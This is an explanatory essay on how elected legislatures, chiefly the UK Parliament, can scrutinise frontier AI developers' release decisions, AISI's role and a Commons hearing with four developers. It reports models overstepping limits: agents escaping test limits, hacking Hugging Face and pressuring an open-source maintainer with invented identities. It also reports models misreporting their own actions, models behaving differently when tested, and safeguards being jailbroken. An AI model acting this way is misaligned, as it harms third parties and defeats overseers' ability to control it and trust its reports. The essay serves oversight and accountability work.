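# How elected legislatures can scrutinise AI developers' decisions to release models

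## What a legislature needs to know about a model release, and how it can find out

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Each company decides for itself when a new model is safe enough to release, and each holds most of the evidence behind that decision. Elected legislatures write the laws that developers work under and fund the government bodies that test models, so they will eventually have to judge whether a company decided well, using evidence that somebody else collected.

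Legislatures had to work out how to get information from others long before AI. After a US force lost a battle in November 1791, the House of Representatives set up a committee to find out why and asked the administration for its papers. President Washington chose to cooperate, but concluded that a president could refuse to hand over papers if disclosing them would injure the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), most people count this as the first formal investigation by Congress. The Service, which does research for members of Congress, wrote the manual mainly about government agencies, but adds that its lessons generally apply to private companies too. A company is less directly accountable to the legislature than an agency, though, and has to account for itself only if a law or an order requires it.

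### What goes into the decision

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, or to use it inside the company (internal deployment). A recent example shows what such a decision involves.

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety team had seen the model carry on with tasks without asking the user's permission, use outside tools when that was unsafe, and give inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A legislator would want more of these test results than the public got. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal did not report which two, according to the Free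 Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

A test result leads to a decision only once somebody has set a threshold. Jain said that OpenAI's Astra model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain also told the newspaper the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. None of these press accounts gives a figure for the bar.

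Legislators can learn little from the capability threshold a model has reached unless they also know its safeguards. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find new security holes and devise an attack on a protected system with no human guiding the steps. Legislators would also need to know what OpenAI put between that ability and the user, and who tried to break those safeguards.

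Jain described a trade-off, which Mint explained as a choice between making the model more persistent with hard tasks and making sure that it did not stray into unsafe or unauthorised ones. A committee would want to know whether anyone on the safety team objected to OpenAI's choice, and who overruled whom. It would also want to know the launch schedule. OpenAI meant Astra for ChatGPT and for its coding product, Codex, and cancelled it a day before the company's annual developer conference. In this case OpenAI put safety ahead of the launch date, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

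Developers publish some of this information. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out in advance which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Companies normally keep internal dissent and commercial timing private. Because system cards accompany releases, a developer that decides not to release a model may publish no card for it. Most of what outsiders know about Astra's rejection, for example, comes from what Jain told one newspaper.

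Brundage and colleagues find that what developers publish rarely gives the precise conditions of a test. Readers can also rarely tell from it whether the results carry over to real use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Some omissions are justified, since a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. The paper argues for outside audits, and some of its contributors work at organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in finding self-reporting inadequate. A committee's staff can check for themselves whether a system card gives the test conditions, but not whether it leaves out a bad result.

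### Two steps, and what gets lost

Unpublished information tends to reach a legislature through the executive (the government of the day and its agencies), which gets it from the developer.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body but not a regulator, tests frontier models with the developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the same under voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. In simulations, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

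When testers depend on a developer's consent, however, the developer can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. Developers usually grant access to non-public material under one-off contracts whose terms few outsiders see. A test's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it.

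Information can also be lost during the test itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it. Rost compares them with COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use in sentencing. COMPAS is opaque because its maker claims trade secrecy, and forced disclosure would largely fix that. Rost argues that when a model behaves differently under test, even full access to the training logs and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) does not solve the problem. Rost alone rated the six arrangements in the study and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. But even a modest version of it should worry a committee, because it means that an honest report of a test that found no problems can still mislead.

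Legislatures' difficulty in following the executive's technical work predates AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls this difficulty the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated technology, but that expertise makes the agencies' work hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. During the Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical emissions case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A legislator listening to an official explain a model evaluation is in much the same position.

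According to Caputo, an overseer must be able to identify both the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it. For AI releases, responsibility is the harder of the two to identify, because a minister can truthfully say that the company made the decision, while the company can truthfully say that the government tested the model.

Secrecy also limits what a legislature can learn. Members of Congress need no security clearance, but the executive branch claims the final say on whether a member has a "need to know" classified material, and the aides who would do most of the reading must first obtain clearance. An agency that needs a developer's consent to test also has a motive to tell a committee less than it knows, because the developer can withdraw that consent. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a medical device before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions,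 keeps a database of harmful events and can order a recall. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong, and a legislature that wants to question it already has a record to work from.

### The means of asking

A legislature can also bypass the executive and ask the developer directly. The table lists the ways it can do this, roughly from most to least forceful, with research staff last because they cannot compel anyone.

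| Means | Whom it reaches | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | Ministers, in the UK | The convention that ministers answer |
| Letter | Anyone, including a developer | Publicity |
| Voluntary hearing | Witnesses who accept | Publicity, and follow-up questions on the spot |
| Sworn testimony | Witnesses under oath | Criminal penalties for lying |
| Subpoena or order for papers | Whoever holds the documents, within legal limits | Contempt proceedings or, in the US, a lawsuit |
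| Reporting duty set by law | Every developer or agency the law covers | The penalties in that law |
| The legislature's own research staff | Published material, and whatever the other means bring in | Skill in framing questions and reading answers |

The Congressional Research Service describes informal contacts and voluntary requests as the unseen but predominant part of congressional investigations. Committees prefer them because they are quicker. But the Supreme Court observed in 1927 that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

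An oath gives witnesses a stronger reason to answer truthfully, and they can testify under oath in private. House committee lawyers can take a deposition, which is a sworn private interview, without a member in the room. The Service thinks witnesses may answer more frankly in that setting. In an inquiry into a model release, a lawyer could use a deposition to question the engineer who ran the tests, whereas the witness at a public hearing tends to be the executive who speaks for the company.

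A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can now issue one on their own authority. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without the consent of the senior minority member. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas. If the recipient refuses to comply, the chamber can sue for a court order or refer the case for prosecution, though prosecution may punish the refusal without producing the document. Federal courts have held that a law against public disclosure does not entitle private parties, including companies, to withhold documents from Congress. Committees can also issue a "friendly subpoena", which gives legal cover to someone who wants to help but fears breaking a secrecy law.

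At Westminster, the cross-party select committees that take evidence on each department can "send for persons, papers and records". According to the Institute for Government, they normally invite witnesses and summon only those who are unwilling. The power covers witnesses in the UK but not ministers, and the sanctions for defying it are mild. When Dominic Cummings ignored a summons, he received only a formal admonishment, according to the Hansard Society.

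The whole House of Commons can call on ministers to produce government papers by passing a motion known as a humble address. A writer for PoliticsHome judges this "fairly effective", provided that the motion's supporters can find time on the floor of the House. The Commons agreed a humble address about Lord Mandelson, unrelated to AI, on 4 February 2026. Ministers published two batches of documents, on 11 March and 1 June, and withheld some material at the request of the police, according to the exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026). The Commons could in principle use such a motion to request AISI's test reports, but not to obtain papers that only the developer holds.

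To order documents, a committee also has to know what to ask for. The Senate Watergate committee learned of President Nixon's Oval Office tapes because one witness, John Dean, suggested that a recording system might exist, and the staff then asked another official, who confirmed it. A committee that wanted the two evaluations on which Astra did worse would have to describe them without knowing their names. A statutory reporting duty partly solves this problem because it specifies beforehand what developers must send.

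### Patrols and alarms

No legislature has time to ask about everything. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to detect and deter violations of its intent. It reads documents, commissions studies, observes work in the field and holds hearings, all of which is costly, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary of the article. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and then focuses on the matters they complain about.

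The Congressional Research Service gives an example of outsiders raising an alarm with Congress. In 2014, the broadcaster CNN and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals. Congress investigated and passed a law. CNN and the inspector general had monitored the hospitals in more depth than members of Congress could have themselves.

For model releases, a patrol would mean picking a release that nobody has complained about and asking for the full test results, the thresholds and the record of who signed off. Committees would need technical staff to interpret this material. Relying on alarms takes fewer resources, but it depends on people who can see the decision. Users see a model only after its release. Before then, the people who could object are employees, hired testers and government officials, and most of them are bound by confidentiality.

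The idea is also difficult to apply to AI developers. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about agencies, which act under statutes, so a bystander can compare what an agency did with what Congress told it to do. A developer that releases a risky model may have violated only its own safety framework, which it can rewrite. Alarms also tend to come late, as in the hospital case, where the veterans were already dead.

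### How much an assurance is worth

If a committee receives a single assurance that a model is safe, how far it should believe this depends on how often the source would call an unsafe model safe. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps among scholars of delegation. One assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and the other assumes that oversight is enough to keep officials in check.

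Take some invented numbers. Before anyone speaks, the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. The source always calls a safe model safe. It calls an unsafe one safe with probability *m*, its miss rate. After the assurance, the chance that the model is unsafe is

0.10 × *m* / (0.10 × *m* + 0.90).

If 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe and the tests miss 80% of them, 80 unsafe models pass along with all 900 safe ones. About 8% of the assurances (80 of 980) are then false. The committee has learned almost nothing, because the chance that a model was unsafe was already only 10% before testing. With a miss rate of 20%, about 2% of the assurances (20 of 920) are false.

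The same arithmetic applies when the assurance passes through a ministry. If officials merely repeat what a developer with the 80% miss rate told them, the figure is still 8%. If a government tester with a 20% miss rate examines the model independently and also passes it, the figure drops to about 1.7%. That drop depends on the tester's errors being independent of the developer's. Two testers who run similar tests on a model that recognises the tests will tend to miss the same thing, so the second pass lowers the figure much less.

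Bad news is different. In this example a source never condemns a safe model, so a warning settles the question. Real testers do raise false alarms, but a developer that gives up a launch date to say its model fell short, as OpenAI did with Astra, is easier to believe than one whose approval lets the launch go ahead. (Silence can be evidence too, if a developer with good results would have had every reason to share them.)

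In practice a committee is not told a source's miss rate, so it has to judge the source's reliability by asking how often it has reached an unfavourable conclusion, what it could see, and whether somebody else could repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, based on how much the auditor has to take on the company's word, which would make part of this explicit. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest grade. They place the best current practice at the lowest grade and consider the top two not yet feasible.

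Four questions matter whenever a legislature tries to scrutinise a release. What information did it ask for? Who held that information: the developer, the executive, or someone who had worked for either? How did what the legislature received differ from what it requested? Could anyone check what it received without relying on the developer's word?

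## The UK AI Security Institute as Parliament's source of information

AISI is part of the British government and can test frontier models, which Parliament cannot do. Its staff often see a model before the public does, try to break its safeguards and tell the developer what they found. MPs and peers who want to know whether a release was sound therefore tend to question the minister responsible for AISI.

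### How AISI gets its models

The government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers agreed voluntarily at the Bletchley Park summit that November to let it test models before release. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and "privileged access" to the way companies develop their models. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

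AISI tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how well the developer's safeguards prevent that. It also studies whether models behave as their makers intended, whether people could control them if they did not, and how far they can sway people's opinions. A May 2026 New York Times feature, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reports that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

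AISI gives such results to the company first. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks the safeguards. The reporter watched the team break another system's safeguards, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. That is a reasonable precaution, but an MP who read the article would know that some company's safeguards had failed without knowing which company's.

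### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes a lot. In late 2024 it released pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both done with its US counterpart. Its more recent posts on named models tend to cover a single subject, such as the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of over 30 models but gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A committee could learn from these publications how fast abilities are growing, but not whether a company should have released a particular model.

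Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs on 28 April 2026 that AISI had tested "over 30 models", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure had not changed since December. Ministers do not appear to have given a newer total, although AISI has since tested at least Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K3. A total is of limited use to Parliament without also knowing how many models AISI wanted to test but could not.

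In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He said AISI aims to publish results where it can.

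Ministers have been more willing to name tested models when the access reflected well on the government. In May, according to Westminster Brief, the same minister told the Commons that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before deployment, and gave Mythos as an example. In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the name of a tested model were too sensitive to disclose, ministers would have had to withhold it on those occasions too.

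### What the science committee wanted in 2024

Shortly before the 2024 general election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for much fuller disclosure. Politico had reported that AISI was failing to get access to some unreleased models despite the Bletchley agreement. The committee wanted the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before deployment, how it had tested them and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to make a requested change. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and set out that developer's justification.

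This list is good because it covers both what AISI found and what the developer did with the results, and a legislature needs both to judge a deployment decision. Very little of this information would help anyone misuse a model. Narayan's answer in January 2026 amounted to a refusal of the first item.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the House of Lords

In June 2026, peers got a chance to ask about a specific release, Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company was criticised for quietly rejecting or downgrading users' requests on national security grounds, and within two days of the release promised to tell users when it did so. The US government then used export controls to freeze Fable 5 and the related but more restricted Mythos 5. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump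 administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes a critic who called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, since it also shut out allied governments that might have used the models for cyber defence.

On 16 June the Lords questioned a minister about the national security implications. The minister began by saying that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A peer then said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and asked whether the government would now give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

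The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models and said that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on protecting themselves. The minister also said that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. In the reply, the minister neither confirmed nor denied that AISI had found a way around the safeguards.

Another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing the "jailbreak" (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) behind the cybersecurity concern. The minister spoke of AISI's "great relationships with frontier developers" and said AISI publishes its findings. But none of the posts listed on AISI's blog up to late November is about pre-launch tests of either model's safeguards.

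The 2024 list gives a way to measure the minister's answers.

| What the science committee wanted to know | What the minister told the Lords about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Which models AISI tested before release | Both |
| The nature of the testing | AISI used its access "to identify risks in advance" |
| A summary of the findings | Mythos in particular posed potential risks; nothing about safeguards |
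| What the developer changed as a result | Nothing |
| What the developer declined to change | Nothing |

The peer gave no source for the claim. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) built into Fable 5, and Anthropic offers it by invitation only. The charge of releasing a model with breakable safeguards therefore fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5.

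AISI's record also makes the claim less damning than it sounded in the chamber. If AISI has found major gaps in every leading model, a peer who hears that it found some in Fable 5 learns almost nothing about whether Fable 5 was worse than the rest. Peers could more usefully have asked how much work it took to exploit them, and whether the same method still worked on launch day. Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses before 9 June, or it may have gone ahead knowing that some remained. The peers had no way to tell which, and the case for a power to block launches is much stronger if Anthropic knew that weaknesses remained.

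### When a developer keeps a model back

AISI can report only on models it has access to. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable US organisations had received it. The Financial Times broke the story and called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

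Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the Prime Minister about the report in the Commons on 9 September. Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Parliament got confirmation from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

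In this one case, a committee got an official answer about a model that AISI could not test. The answer came after a newspaper had already reported the matter, and its explanation added nothing to Anthropic's own statement of who had access.

Later that month Politico gave a fuller explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's access seems to depend on the US government's goodwill as well as the developers'. Companies may do what their own government asks even if they have the "trusted relationships" with AISI that De Zoete had stressed.

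On 12 October Narayan, by then Minister for AI and attending Cabinet, announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government had spent weeks talking to the US government and the developers "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. MPs therefore could not easily ask what access the talks had recovered or what Britain had offered in return. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

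### AISI's own accident

When AISI released its trends report in December 2025, the government's press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", but seven months later a model did show such behaviour in AISI's tests.

In July 2026 AISI put seven models through 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to break into. To measure the most the models could do, it left them connected to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs an agent took action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort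 by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the count is weak evidence of how often the model would do this elsewhere.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the attempts had come close to succeeding.

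AISI acknowledged that it was partly responsible. In some runs it had misconfigured the task, which made it falsely appear to the agent that success required going beyond the test. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had also not built any monitoring of the test as it ran. The agent's behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and staff then contained it within about an hour.

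The August report did not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. On 23 October AISI published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the project and draws broader lessons about model behaviour and oversight.

AISI deserves credit for publishing more about its own mistakes than most organisations would. But it ran the tests, investigated the incident and wrote both accounts itself. It said it would work with METR on an independent review, though the two were still discussing the scope. By the time iTnews reported on the incident, AISI had also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic planned to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts for the model's alignment (whether it behaved as its makers intended), but that would not establish whether AISI was running its tests safely.

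### Who scrutinises the evaluator

A select committee would be the natural body to question AISI. In July, before anyone outside AISI knew of the incident, the Business and Trade Committee had requested a meeting with AISI for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. De Zoete later appeared before the committee.

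A government reorganisation that July had also made it less clear which committee should scrutinise AISI. AISI had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the science committee oversaw. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises committee papers, Narayan's new post straddled the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department, and Byrne wrote to the business secretary asking him to clarify the department's remit so that Parliament could scrutinise it. Two committees now had some claim to oversee AISI, which could increase scrutiny or lead each to leave the awkward questions to the other.

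Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the government thought of the incident, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether those requirements were adequate. She also asked how much confidence the government had in developers' pre-deployment tests and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

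These are sensible questions, but a minister could answer most of them with a paragraph of general assurance. The letter does not ask for any AISI test results or mention AISI's own incident, which happened in the same month as OpenAI's and became public the month before the letter.

The rest of the letter is about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made of the conflict of interest. Clifford soon resigned from ARIA, and Byrne complained that the department had not told the business committee directly. Onwurah had asked for a reply by 18 September and meant to publish it, but her committee does not appear to have published one by early December.

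### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November Burnham read out parts of a letter from AISI to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other select committees. AISI had sent the letter over the weekend, and no one in Parliament had asked for the information. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

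The government published the letter the same day. The letter also warned that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun. AISI added that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough to control much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises Politico's report.

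AISI wrote the letter, but Prime Minister Burnham chose which passages MPs heard and asked AISI to publish the whole, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The reading coincided with the announcement of a new Cabinet committee on AI and of four principles that Burnham wants other countries to adopt during Britain's G20 presidency, and it was a strong argument for both. Downing Street describes the letter as a briefing on growing risks, but does not say whether Burnham requested it or suggested what it should cover.

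That does not make AISI's warning less sincere. Publishing the letter let MPs check whether Burnham had quoted it fairly, but they seem to have had little or no time to read it before asking their questions. The letter was about the whole field, and press accounts of it mention no finding about any particular release. A prime minister who found such a letter inconvenient could have withheld it, and the committee would not have known to ask for it.

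### How far Parliament can rely on AISI

The best argument for relying on AISI is that no other body answerable to Parliament through ministers knows as much. In April it was the only government body outside the US to get Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A select committee with a handful of staff could not have done that, whatever its legal powers. Companies may also show a friendly research institute things they would keep from a regulator. Narayan told MPs that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. If that is true, AISI's work protects the public whether or not Parliament hears about it.

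AISI also publishes unfavourable findings. It reported on its own failed test, and on 28 September it published unflattering simulation results for GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that it is not only trying to keep developers happy. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra several weeks earlier, so Parliament could use the results to judge the release decision only in hindsight.

Critics usually begin by objecting that AISI needs developers' consent to test their models, which gives it a motive to go easy on them in public. That motive exists, but there is no sign so far that any company has withheld a model from AISI to punish it for something it published. Anthropic more likely withheld Mythos 5.1 because of pressure from the US government. A British statute might not have prevented this, because the US government could still have told Anthropic to wait. But a statute could make testing by AISI a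 condition of offering a model in Britain, so that a developer who launched a model without it would have to forgo the British market.

Ministers have avoided saying whether they want to give AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to, the answer, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), praised AI's opportunities and the work of existing regulators but did not mention AISI. A member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions that October. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, raised the question again in the Commons, saying that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that a number of those images were already illegal. Dodds's example shows a limit that would remain even if every developer had to cooperate with AISI, which concentrates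 on the gravest dangers. A model can do well on tests for those dangers and still hurt a lot of people.

Ministerial control seems a more serious problem for Parliament than developers' consent. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This gets technical warnings to the top of government quickly, but makes it harder for a committee to distinguish AISI's evidence from advice to the Prime Minister, which governments usually keep private. When the government renamed AISI in 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the science committee promising to "continue to update both Houses" on its work, but this leaves ministers to decide what counts as an update.

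The confidentiality that ministers cite is justified for some of what AISI knows, such as a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model, or a company's unreleased plans. That justification does not extend to the names of models AISI has tested, once they are on sale, the names of developers that refused access, or the fact that AISI asked for a change and the developer said no. AISI is part of the government and already holds this information, so the Commons could demand it from ministers without needing anything from a developer. For the peers who asked about Fable 5, knowing whether the developer had refused a change AISI asked for would have been more useful than the rest of the minister's answers.

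## The House of Commons questions four developers, October 2026

When peers wanted to know why Anthropic had released Fable 5, they could only ask a minister. Four months later, on 13 October 2026, a Commons committee spent an afternoon questioning Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Five weeks later, the committee published a report calling for a new law and a new regulator.

Liam Byrne chaired the committee, which had recently been renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match the enlarged business department. Seven of its eleven members are Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat.

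### The letters

Byrne went to the government first, writing to Kanishka Narayan on 16 September about ministers' approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, confirming that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and enclosed an article he had written for the Times, to which his letter added little.

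On 22 September the committee sent the four developers ten questions. These covered compulsory safety testing, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of the executives who authorise a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). MPs also asked whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model and signs that people had lost control of one. The committee requested written responses before the hearing and gave the companies until 29 September to say whether they would attend. All four accepted. The committee had only invited them, although LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* says MPs "summoned" them.

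Two of these topics, training data and responsibility for releases, could have given MPs new information. Details of the training data can help an evaluator work out whether a model had already seen the test questions. Asking who authorises a release, and what happens to that person if it goes wrong, could give a committee the name of the person responsible. But most of the topics concern which rules the companies would accept, and a company can answer that without revealing anything about a model. If MPs had asked each developer to list its serious incidents over the past year, they could have checked the list. Press accounts of the hearing quote only spoken answers, and none mentions a written reply.

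MPs could also draw on researchers at the House of Commons Library, which briefs members impartially. The day before the hearing, the Library published an introduction to the subject, *AI safety*. In it, Rough (2026) warns that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. This is useful background for a member new to the subject, but to cross-examine a company about one release, the member would also need somebody to go through that model's system card beforehand and mark what was missing.

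### Three panels in three hours

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three one-hour panels for the day. At two o'clock MPs heard Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, a panel that included former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. At three they heard the developers: Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. At four they heard Henry de Zoete, AISI's director; Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a director general at the business department.

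This order was sensible because MPs could hear from insiders how a company makes its decisions and then ask the company about it within the hour, which they did, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Because the officials came last, MPs could also ask them what the government could do if a company's assurances turned out to be wrong.

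The former employees gave evidence before the companies did, so they could not point out evasive answers. MPs had an hour with the four companies, or about 15 minutes for each, including the time spent asking questions. The companies sent policy staff, who can say what their company supports but are unlikely to have run a safety test or approved a launch.

Byrne told Wired that he wanted the hearing to expose how far apart the companies were and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, Infobae reports. The hearing went well on those terms. But MPs would ask different questions if their aim were to find out whether a particular release was sound.

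### Where the developers differed

Booth-Smith told MPs that the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious, saying that some elements should be compulsory, starting with incident reporting, and that relying wholly on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta committed to binding rules. When MPs asked Larter directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, he said that Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. Sherman was glad that Britain already had regulators for each sector.

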